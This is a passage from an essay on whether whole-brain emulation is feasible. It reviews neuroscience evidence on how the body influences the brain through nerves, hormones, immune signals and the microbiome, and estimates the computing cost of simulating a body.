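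The gut also contains tens of trillions of bacteria, whose products can excite the gut's neurons, enter the blood or affect immune cells. Feeding mice one species, *Lactobacillus rhamnosus*, reduced their anxious behaviour, but not if the vagus had been cut. Gut microbes from chronically stressed mice made other mice behave as if depressed, again only if the vagus was intact. According to Monti and Aglioti, treatments that alter people's gut bacteria generally improve learning and memory. Such treatments also change digestion, diet and inflammation, so an improvement doesn't show that the bacteria sent the brain a specific signal.

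### Hormones, nutrients and immune signals

The cells lining the brain's blood vessels form a barrier to many substances. Steroid hormones such as cortisol cross it easily, while insulin and some other hormones need transporters. A few small brain regions have a leakier barrier and can detect substances in the blood directly. Humans have more than 50 known hormones. Blood carries them around the body in about a minute, but many work by switching genes on or off, which takes hours or days. The brain responds much faster to losing its blood supply, and a person loses consciousness within about ten seconds.

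The hormone leptin has one of the clearest effects on human behaviour. Fat cells release it, signalling to the brain how much fat the body has stored. In 1999, Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues treated a nine-year-old girl who had been unable to make leptin since birth. She was constantly hungry and weighed more than 94 kilograms. With daily leptin injections, her appetite fell and she lost 16 kilograms in a year. The study had only one patient and no placebo, but children with the same rare condition have since responded similarly.

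Immune cells communicate through proteins called cytokines. These can affect the brain through the leaky parts of the blood-brain barrier and through the vagus nerve, according to *Fatigue, Sleep, and Autoimmune and Related Disorders*. In 2001, Abraham Reichenberg and colleagues gave 20 healthy men a small dose of a bacterial toxin in one session and salt water in another, without telling them which was which. The toxin raised their cytokine levels for several hours. It also made them more anxious and depressed and worsened their memory, by roughly half to two-thirds of a standard deviation. The men didn't report feeling physically ill, so the change in mood was probably not just a reaction to feeling unwell.

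### Routes that scientists found recently

Scientists are still discovering connections between the brain and the body. Jin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A body–brain circuit that regulates body inflammatory responses*, identified a group of brainstem neurons that controls how strongly a mouse's immune system reacts.

They first injected mice with an inflammatory molecule from the outer membrane of bacteria and looked for brain cells that had recently been active. Many were in the part of the brainstem where signals from the vagus arrive. Cutting the vagus below the diaphragm removed about 80% of the response, and the rest was not clearly different from the response to a salt water injection. These neurons did not respond in mice whose immune cells could not detect the molecule, so the brain was reacting to the immune system rather than to the molecule itself.

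The team then used a genetic method that marks only the neurons active at a chosen time, which let them switch those neurons off or on later. With the neurons off, the same injection caused a runaway reaction. One cytokine that promotes inflammation rose to about four times its usual level, and one that restrains it fell by two-thirds. With the neurons switched on, the inflammatory cytokines fell by nearly 70% and the restraining one rose almost tenfold. Switching the neurons on in healthy mice did not change cytokine levels.

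Jin and colleagues gave mice different cytokines and recorded the responses of 423 vagal neurons. Only 21 responded to the cytokines that promote inflammation, and another 11 responded to the one that restrains it. Activating the neurons that respond to the restraining cytokine saved about 90% of mice from a dose of the bacterial molecule that killed every untreated mouse within four days. Too much activity in the circuit can also do harm, as it left mice with a *Salmonella* infection carrying far more bacteria.

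Anatomists had long known about the vagus and this part of the brainstem, but they did not know that 5% of the recorded neurons signaled inflammation or that the brain used those signals to adjust it. The team has still not identified the path by which signals from the brainstem reach the immune system. The experiments measured inflammation rather than thought, so any effect of this circuit on a mouse's memory or mood remains to be tested.

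The discovery of lymphatic vessels around the brain was a bigger surprise, because scientists had overlooked a physical structure. Lymphatic vessels drain fluid and immune cells from tissue, and according to textbooks, the brain had none. In 2015, Antoine Louveau and colleagues in Virginia were studying how immune cells leave the membranes around a mouse's brain. These membranes tear easily, so the team preserved them while they were still attached to the skull and examined them whole. They saw immune cells lined up inside vessels that were not blood vessels, and tests confirmed that these were lymphatic. A team in Helsinki independently reported the vessels the same year, and in 2017 researchers used MRI to see them in living people. An Italian anatomist, Paolo Mascagni, had described such vessels in the 18th century, but few later anatomists believed him.

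Damaging these vessels makes mice worse at some learning tasks. But the vessels seem to work mainly as a drain, so they may affect thought by keeping the brain healthy rather than by carrying information. Even the familiar nerves are not completely mapped. *The human vagal complex* (2025) describes a new method for tracing the human vagus in three dimensions from the brainstem to the abdomen.

### When the body is damaged, replaced or cut off

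A complete spinal cord injury in the neck removes feeling and voluntary movement from most of the body, but people with such injuries keep their memories, language and personalities. The evidence on emotion is mixed. In 1966 George Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paralysed, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries. Many said they felt fear and anger less strongly than before, especially those injured higher up. However, they were comparing their feelings with memories from years earlier, and their lives had changed in many other ways. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues found that people with spinal injuries still had intense emotions, sometimes stronger than before the injury. The injury leaves the vagus nerve and the bloodstream intact, so the brain still receives a lot of information from the body.

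Locked-in syndrome usually results from a brainstem stroke that blocks nearly all voluntary movement except eye movement. Many patients can still feel their bodies. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated a memoir by blinking as an assistant recited the alphabet. In a 2011 survey of 65 patients, 47 described themselves as happy. Those who answered may have been doing better than those who did not, but the survey shows that a person can keep a rich mental life with almost no control over the body.

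Some people lose sensation but can still move. At 19, Ian Waterman lost all sense of touch and body position below the neck after an infection, although he could still feel pain and temperature. At first he could not control his limbs, even though his muscles worked. He learned to walk again by watching his body and planning each movement, and he would collapse if the lights went out. His intelligence and memories were unaffected, but he had lost the ability to move without thinking about it.

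Before effective drugs existed, surgeons routinely treated stomach ulcers by cutting the abdominal branches of the vagus nerve. The recognised side effects are mostly digestive. Doctors would have noticed lost memories or a change of character during ordinary follow-up, but probably not a small change in anxiety like the one seen in rats.

A heart transplant cuts all the nerves to the heart, and only some of them grow back. Monti and Aglioti report that patients become worse at sensing their heartbeats for some months, and that the brain's response to each beat is still weaker a year later. Almost 40% of long-term survivors do poorly on cognitive tests. But up to 85% of people with heart failure already have some cognitive impairment, partly from poor blood flow to the brain, so these problems can't all be attributed to the missing nerves. The review also describes a man with a mechanical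 pump supporting his own heart. He felt as if he had two hearts, and relied more on the pump when asked to tap out his heartbeat. He also had trouble working out what other people were thinking, but a single case can't show that the pump was the cause.

In popular stories, transplant patients acquire their donors' tastes. In 1992, Benjamin Bunzel and colleagues in Vienna asked 47 heart recipients whether their personality had changed. 79% said it had not, and 15% said it had changed because they had nearly died. Only three people thought the new heart had changed them. Knowing that they carried a stranger's heart could have led them to believe this, and a few drastic changes are unsurprising after major surgery and powerful drugs.

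The most extreme experiments separate the brain from the body's organs. In 1970, Robert White and colleagues attached monkeys' heads to other monkeys' bodies, joining the blood vessels but not the spinal cords. The heads woke up, followed movement with their eyes and tried to bite. The monkeys soon died, and until then their brains still received blood, hormones and nutrients from a living body. In 2023, a team led by Juan Pascual in Texas used a pump to control the blood supply to anaesthetised pigs' brains separately from the supply to the rest of their bodies. Electrical activity in the brain stayed nearly normal for about five hours.

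In 2019, Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues at Yale pumped an artificial fluid through pig brains from a slaughterhouse, starting four hours after death. After six hours of pumping, many cells were using oxygen and glucose, and neurons in slices cut from the brains could still fire. The experiment shows that brain cells can survive longer than scientists had thought. It doesn't show that a brain can think without a body, because the brains had no organised electrical activity, but the fluid also contained drugs that suppress it. Nobody has kept a conscious brain going for weeks or months with no living body attached, so there is no direct evidence about the slower effects of losing the body.

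### Can memories exist outside the brain?

In 2024, Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues at New York University reported that human kidney cells show a well-known feature of learning called the spacing effect, in which people remember more if they space out their study than if they do it all at once. The team engineered these cells, and cells from a nerve-tissue tumour, to produce a light-emitting enzyme whenever they activated a genetic switch that neurons use in forming long-term memories. They exposed the cells to chemicals that set off some of the same internal reactions as learning. Four three-minute pulses, ten minutes apart, produced a stronger and longer-lasting response than one 12-minute pulse. Blocking either of two proteins important for memory in neurons removed the advantage of spacing the pulses.

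The cells therefore kept a record of when past chemical signals arrived, and it still affected which genes were active a day later. This is memory in a broad sense, like the immune system's memory of an infection. The experiment does not show that the kidneys of a living person store experiences, or that the brain could read such a record. All cells inherit the same genes, so it is unsurprising that neurons use chemical machinery also found in other cells.

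Some animals keep learned behaviour outside the brain. In 2013, Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin trained flatworms to feed in a dish with a rough floor, then cut off their heads. After the worms regrew their heads and brains, they needed a brief reminder, but then settled in the dish faster than untrained worms. The rest of the body must have retained some trace of the training, perhaps in its other nerves. People can't regrow a brain, so the result is weak evidence about human memory.

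The spinal cord is a closer comparison. Rats whose spinal cords have been cut off from their brains can still learn to hold up a leg if lowering it brings a shock. The human spinal cord may likewise store adjustments to reflexes and practised movements. But cutting the spinal cord in the neck does not erase a person's memories of their past. Nor does it stop them from forming new memories of events, as damage to the hippocampus can.

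## Do bodily influences, known or unknown, change the case for feasibility?

The body's effects on the brain would be a serious obstacle to emulation if modellers had to copy the organs that cause them. According to the interface argument, an emulation needs the right inputs at the brain's boundary, not the organs that produce them. The body can affect the brain only through nerve fibres, blood and other fluids, or physical influences such as pressure and heat. A neuron that receives a spike from the vagus nerve responds in the same way whether a stomach or a computer program caused the spike.

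Equations make the argument more precise. A brain in state *x* receives inputs *I* and produces outputs *O*. If *b* is the state of the body and its surroundings, then

b(t+1) = h(O(t), b(t)) and I(t) = k(b(t)).

The rule *h* describes how the brain's commands change the body, and *k* describes how the body's state turns into signals to the brain. Modellers need versions of *h* and *k* that give the brain the right inputs, but these can work quite differently from a real body. A project to emulate a brain therefore only has to simulate the body, not emulate it.

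The brain model still has to respond to these inputs correctly. Supplying the right amount of cortisol has no effect if the model has no rule for how cortisol affects neurons. A network of simple point neurons can receive nerve signals, but it needs extra rules before hormones or immune molecules can change what it does. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, along with light and sound, among the inputs that embodiment has to supply. They regard the need to emulate the entire body as an empirical question.

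### Why recorded inputs are not enough

A program has to calculate how the body responds to the emulated brain, because the signals a brain receives depend on what it does. Replaying signals recorded from a real body fails as soon as the emulation does something that the original brain did not. For example, if the emulation looks left while the recording comes from eyes that looked right, it receives the wrong picture.

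The faster the body responds to the brain, the sooner a recording of bodily signals becomes inaccurate. An eye movement changes the signals in the optic nerve within a fraction of a second, and a command to the heart changes its next few beats. Leptin levels mostly follow the body's fat stores, so a fixed daily pattern might be enough for a week, but not for a year in which the emulation eats more than the original did. A short experiment could therefore use a much simpler simulated body than an emulation meant to run for a lifetime.

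Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, discuss a dilemma from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro that resembles the interface argument. Shapiro asks why a brain in a tank wouldn't work normally if its artificial inputs exactly matched those it would get from a body. But if nobody can match the inputs exactly, the imagined case is impossible and proves nothing. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that identical inputs don't guarantee identical states, because tiny differences between two brains grow. They also think an exact match is probably impossible, because most inputs result from the brain's own unpredictable activity.

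They may well be right about exact matching, but an emulation doesn't need it. Two perfect copies of a person in two identical bodies would diverge for the same reasons. The emulation only needs inputs that a body might have produced in response to what the brain did.

Chiel and Beer (1997) argued in *The brain has a body* that adaptive behaviour depends on interactions among the nervous system, the body and the environment. The body filters the signals that reach the nervous system and shapes the effects of its commands. The same commands would move a heavier or weaker body differently, so an accurate brain model alone is not enough to determine what a person would do. This is a strong reason to give an emulation a body, but it doesn't show that the body has to be biological.

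Research on a sea slug suggests that the body's contribution can be complicated. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010) describes a model by Vladimir Brezina and colleagues of how the slug *Aplysia* feeds. Its nervous system sends partly random commands, and its muscles respond slowly, in a way that depends on their recent history. Only nerves and muscles working together produce effective feeding. Brezina's team concluded that the body's periphery can rival the nervous system in computing capability, in vertebrates too.

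Taken literally, this would roughly double the computing power an emulation needs. At the recent rate of progress, supercomputers double in power in about 16 months. Doubling is probably a large overestimate for people, who have 86 billion neurons in the brain and only several hundred muscles.

### What a simulated body would cost

Suppose five million nerve fibres carry signals to the brain, including about two million in the optic nerves and roughly 170,000 in the vagus nerves. At 10 spikes a second per fibre, the brain receives 50 million spikes a second. Spikes arrive at the brain's synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. If each incoming fibre ends in 1,000 synapses, the fibres together account for at most 0.5% of that total, and the estimates for the brain already include those synapses.

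Simulating the rest of the body needs some additional computing power. The table uses generous assumptions, including the highest published estimate for the number of neurons in the gut.

| Part of the body | Assumptions | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gut neurons | 600 million, with five detailed compartments each | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Spinal cord neurons | 170 million, with five detailed compartments each | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
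| Signals in the blood | 500 molecules, updated once a second, with two operations per molecule for every neuron in the brain | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Bones and muscles | One full-body model in a physics engine | less than 10¹³ |

The total is about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1% of what a brain model with equally detailed neurons needs. With point neurons in the gut and spinal cord, it falls to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess for matching the brain's task performance. A body simulation might not need to model the gut's individual neurons if a simpler program can calculate the signals the gut sends to the brain.

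The figure for bones and muscles comes from physics engines, programs that calculate how objects move and collide. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a full-body model with 416 muscles and ran 8,192 copies at once on a single H100 chip. Together the copies advanced 13,000 steps a second, including the time spent training the network that controlled them. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (He, Bakowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 steps a second as half the earlier control rate, so each MuscleMimic step probably covers a hundredth of a second. If so, the chip simulated the equivalent of 130 bodies in real time. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so one body needs less than 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, even if the program used the chip's full capacity.

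This measures the amount of arithmetic, but doesn't show that the program could run one body at natural speed. Each of the 8,192 copies took fewer than two steps a second, so it moved more than 60 times slower than a person. With 128 copies, each took about ten steps a second, a tenth of natural speed. These speeds include training, which an emulation's body would not need, and engineers would write a program for a single body differently.

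*Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated human body with about 700 muscles. After 20 minutes of training on one consumer graphics card, the controller could follow recorded human movements it had not been trained on, with joint positions off by 18 millimetres on average. The paper explains that human bodies are harder to simulate than robots because some joints, such as those in the shoulder, move together, and because contact can occur anywhere on the body.

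Current body models can move realistically without using their muscles as people do. Li and colleagues' model walked with joint angles that closely matched those of real people (an average correlation of 0.9), but the team found that imitating movement does not ensure realistic muscle activity. The physics engine they used also treats tendons as unable to stretch. According to *Beyond Kinematics* (2026), it is unclear how well such models predict human muscle activity. Accurate muscles matter more for an emulation than for an animated character, because an emulated brain would send commands suited to real muscles and might stumble in a body that responds differently. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* lists how much detail body models need among the field's pressing questions.

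These bodies also consist only of bones, joints and muscles. An emulation would need additional models of the senses, heart, lungs, gut, glands and immune system. Those models would probably need little computation, but researchers would have to find out what signals each organ sends and when.

### The brain in a vat

Cosmelli and Thompson asked what it would take to keep a brain working in a tank, and concluded that a brain needs a body. The tank would need fluid to carry away waste, a circulation that sends more blood to any region that becomes active, and a supply of glucose, which the brain normally regulates partly through hormones from the adrenal glands. All of these systems would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment, and the brain would have to control its own senses and muscles. They propose that any tank able to do this would be a substitute body.

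Much of this argument does not apply to a computer model, because simulated neurons don't die without oxygen. Modellers can hold oxygen and glucose at healthy levels and leave out the circulation. If they want the emulation to feel faint or think poorly in stale air, they can add a rule for how those levels affect its neurons. But the emulation still needs something that responds as a body would. Thompson and Cosmelli say that this substitute has to function like a body but need not be made of the same materials, so on that point they agree with the interface argument.

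They do insist that the substitute's senses and muscles be "synthetic, not virtual". They rely partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1991 that no computer could calculate the right signal for every nerve fibre, and that there are too many possible movements to store the answers in advance. Storing them is indeed hopeless, but a simulated body has to calculate only the result of the movement that happens, which physics engines now do for hundreds of muscles. Producing the right signal in every fibre of the optic nerve is harder, because it requires an accurate model of the retina as well as the scene.

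Thompson and Cosmelli write mainly about consciousness. In their view, an isolated brain going through its normal states would experience nothing, just as a stomach outside the body going through the motions of digestion would digest nothing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also connect experience to the biology of living things. If these views are right, an emulation might feel nothing, but it could still reproduce the brain's causal processes and behaviour. They would affect whether a working model is possible only if the relevant biological property also changed what the brain does. Modellers would then have to include it like any other cause.

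*Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible* (2017), a blog post replying to Seth, suggests giving a copied mind a new nervous system that sends signals similar to the old one's. The post acknowledges that this requires an extremely good understanding of the pathways between brain and body, but says anyone able to copy a brain would probably have it. That may be optimistic, since a brain scan doesn't show what signals the body sends.

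### Does it have to be the original body?

The essay *Embodied Brain*, about preserving people's brains after death, argues that the body is necessary but replaceable. It distinguishes temporary states, such as an episode of depression, from lasting traits, such as shyness or honesty. Other organs affect a person's states, while the brain holds their traits and long-term memories. People whose thyroid gland fails often become depressed and forgetful. Taking the missing hormone can reverse this, and few people worry that the treatment has turned them into someone else.

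A harder case is a person born with slightly too much insulin, who has always become irritable after missing a meal. Their family might regard this as part of their personality, and a new pancreas would remove it. The essay calls the irritability a long-lasting state, but says the distinction is partly a matter of words. Modellers who wanted to preserve the irritability could give the simulated body the same insulin problem.

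Some evidence suggests the details of a particular body matter. In experiments that Cosmelli and Thompson describe, Thomas Mrsic-Flogel and colleagues let infant ferrets hear sounds as if through adult ears. They found that during development, the auditory cortex seems to change how it represents the location of sounds entirely because the ears change. An emulated person given differently shaped ears might therefore have trouble locating sounds at first. But the experimenters supplied the adult ears artificially, so modellers could presumably supply the person's own ears in the same way, using a scan.

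Measurements at this scale are easy compared with mapping synapses. No known effect of the body on the brain requires mapping the whole body in as much detail as the brain. Because a body has about 50 times the volume of a brain, doing that within ten years would take about 1.5 million electron microscopes, compared with 30,000 for the brain alone.

A substitute body would still lack some details of the original. *Embodied Brain* accepts that nobody could work out the exact insulation of the nerves in a person's limbs from the brain alone. The person might have different sensations and have to relearn how to move, which could matter a great deal to a musician or an athlete.

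Evidence from transplants and injuries is also limited, because people lose or replace only part of the body at a time. A patient with a new nerve connection can use their other senses to learn what its signals mean. An emulation in an entirely new body would have no familiar senses, and its builders might not know which fibre should carry which signal. *Embodied Brain* replies that the brain's sensory areas contain orderly maps. In the visual cortex, for example, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the field of view.

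This is a good answer for vision but a weaker one for the vagus nerve, where anatomists still disagree about the number of fibres. Getting used to a new body also depends on learning, and the rules by which human synapses change are among the least understood aspects of the brain. The essay rates the remaining uncertainty as very low, which seems too confident. It acknowledges that its conclusions rest mainly on general neuroscience, because the direct evidence is mostly people's reports that they still feel like themselves.

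### What would an undiscovered system have to do?

An undiscovered bodily system would seriously threaten feasibility if it sent the brain an enormous amount of information, exchanged signals with it very quickly, or stored something about the person that the brain does not.

Scientists are very unlikely to have missed an enormous flow of information. A fibre that carries 10 spikes a second to 1,000 synapses adds 20,000 FLOP/s to the model, if each spike takes two operations at each synapse. Adding 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 50 billion such fibres, 10,000 times as many as the five million assumed above, and anatomists could not have overlooked them. Blood could carry many unknown molecules, but their levels usually change slowly. If there were 10,000 such molecules and every neuron responded to each one, updating them once a second would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 1% of what the five-compartment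 brain model needs.

A fast exchange between brain and body would have to use nerves or a physical force, because blood takes about a minute to go around the body. Scientists may well find more such exchanges in known nerves. The brainstem circuit that controls inflammation in mice is a recent example, although its effects on the body are slow. Modellers would have to add any such circuit to the simulated body. This would make emulation infeasible only if the body's side of the exchange were about as complex as the brain, and nothing found in people so far is close to that complex.

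If the body stored personal memories, scanning the brain would not be enough. But people with severed spinal cords or transplanted organs keep their personal memories. *Embodied Brain* calls the claim that transplants transfer memories anecdotal and weak. It adds that even if an organ held a memory, the brain would have to express it, so a complete record of the brain might be enough. This argument fails if the organ holds the only copy, but there is no good evidence that any organ does.

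A more likely problem is a slow signal that takes little computing power to simulate but shifts the activity of many neurons in the same direction. Biologists discovered the hormone leptin only in 1994. Suppose someone had built an accurate emulation before then, with neurons that respond to leptin but no leptin in the simulated blood. It might have been constantly hungry, like the girl born unable to make the hormone. Its builders would have noticed the hunger without knowing the cause. They could have reduced it by adjusting the neurons that control appetite, but the hunger would still not have changed properly as the emulation gained or lost weight.

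How neurons are recorded affects how well a model captures bodily influences. A neuron in a healthy living animal is exposed to normal levels of every signal in the blood, including unknown ones, so a model fitted to such recordings includes their average effect and misses only the effects of changes in those levels. A neuron in a slice of tissue sits in an artificial fluid, so a model fitted to slice recordings may lack the signals' effects entirely. Comparing the two kinds of recording could reveal that something is missing before anyone identifies it.

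### What each goal needs from the body

The body hardly matters for matching the brain's performance on tasks. A machine that reviews scientific papers can receive text directly and does not need hunger or a heartbeat. People with locked-in syndrome can think and write with almost no control over their bodies.

An emulation of a generic human brain needs the full range of normal bodily signals, but they don't have to match any particular person's. Supplying them takes little computing power. Most of the added work is learning how each hormone and immune molecule affects each type of neuron, as researchers must already do for neuromodulators. They can do much of this in animals. The body therefore makes the project longer, but probably doesn't determine whether it is feasible. Early emulations might well have abnormal moods, sleep or appetite, and their builders would have to find the causes.

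Emulating a particular person also requires facts about their body, such as their usual hormone levels and the shape of their ears and limbs. Doctors could measure most of these while the person was alive. Mapping the spinal cord along with the brain would help to preserve reflexes and practised movements. Present evidence doesn't suggest that losing the rest of the body would erase memories of past events, so it doesn't rule out this goal either. But the risk from unknown signals is greatest here, because a small, lasting change in mood or drive could make someone seem like a different person to their family even if their memories were intact.
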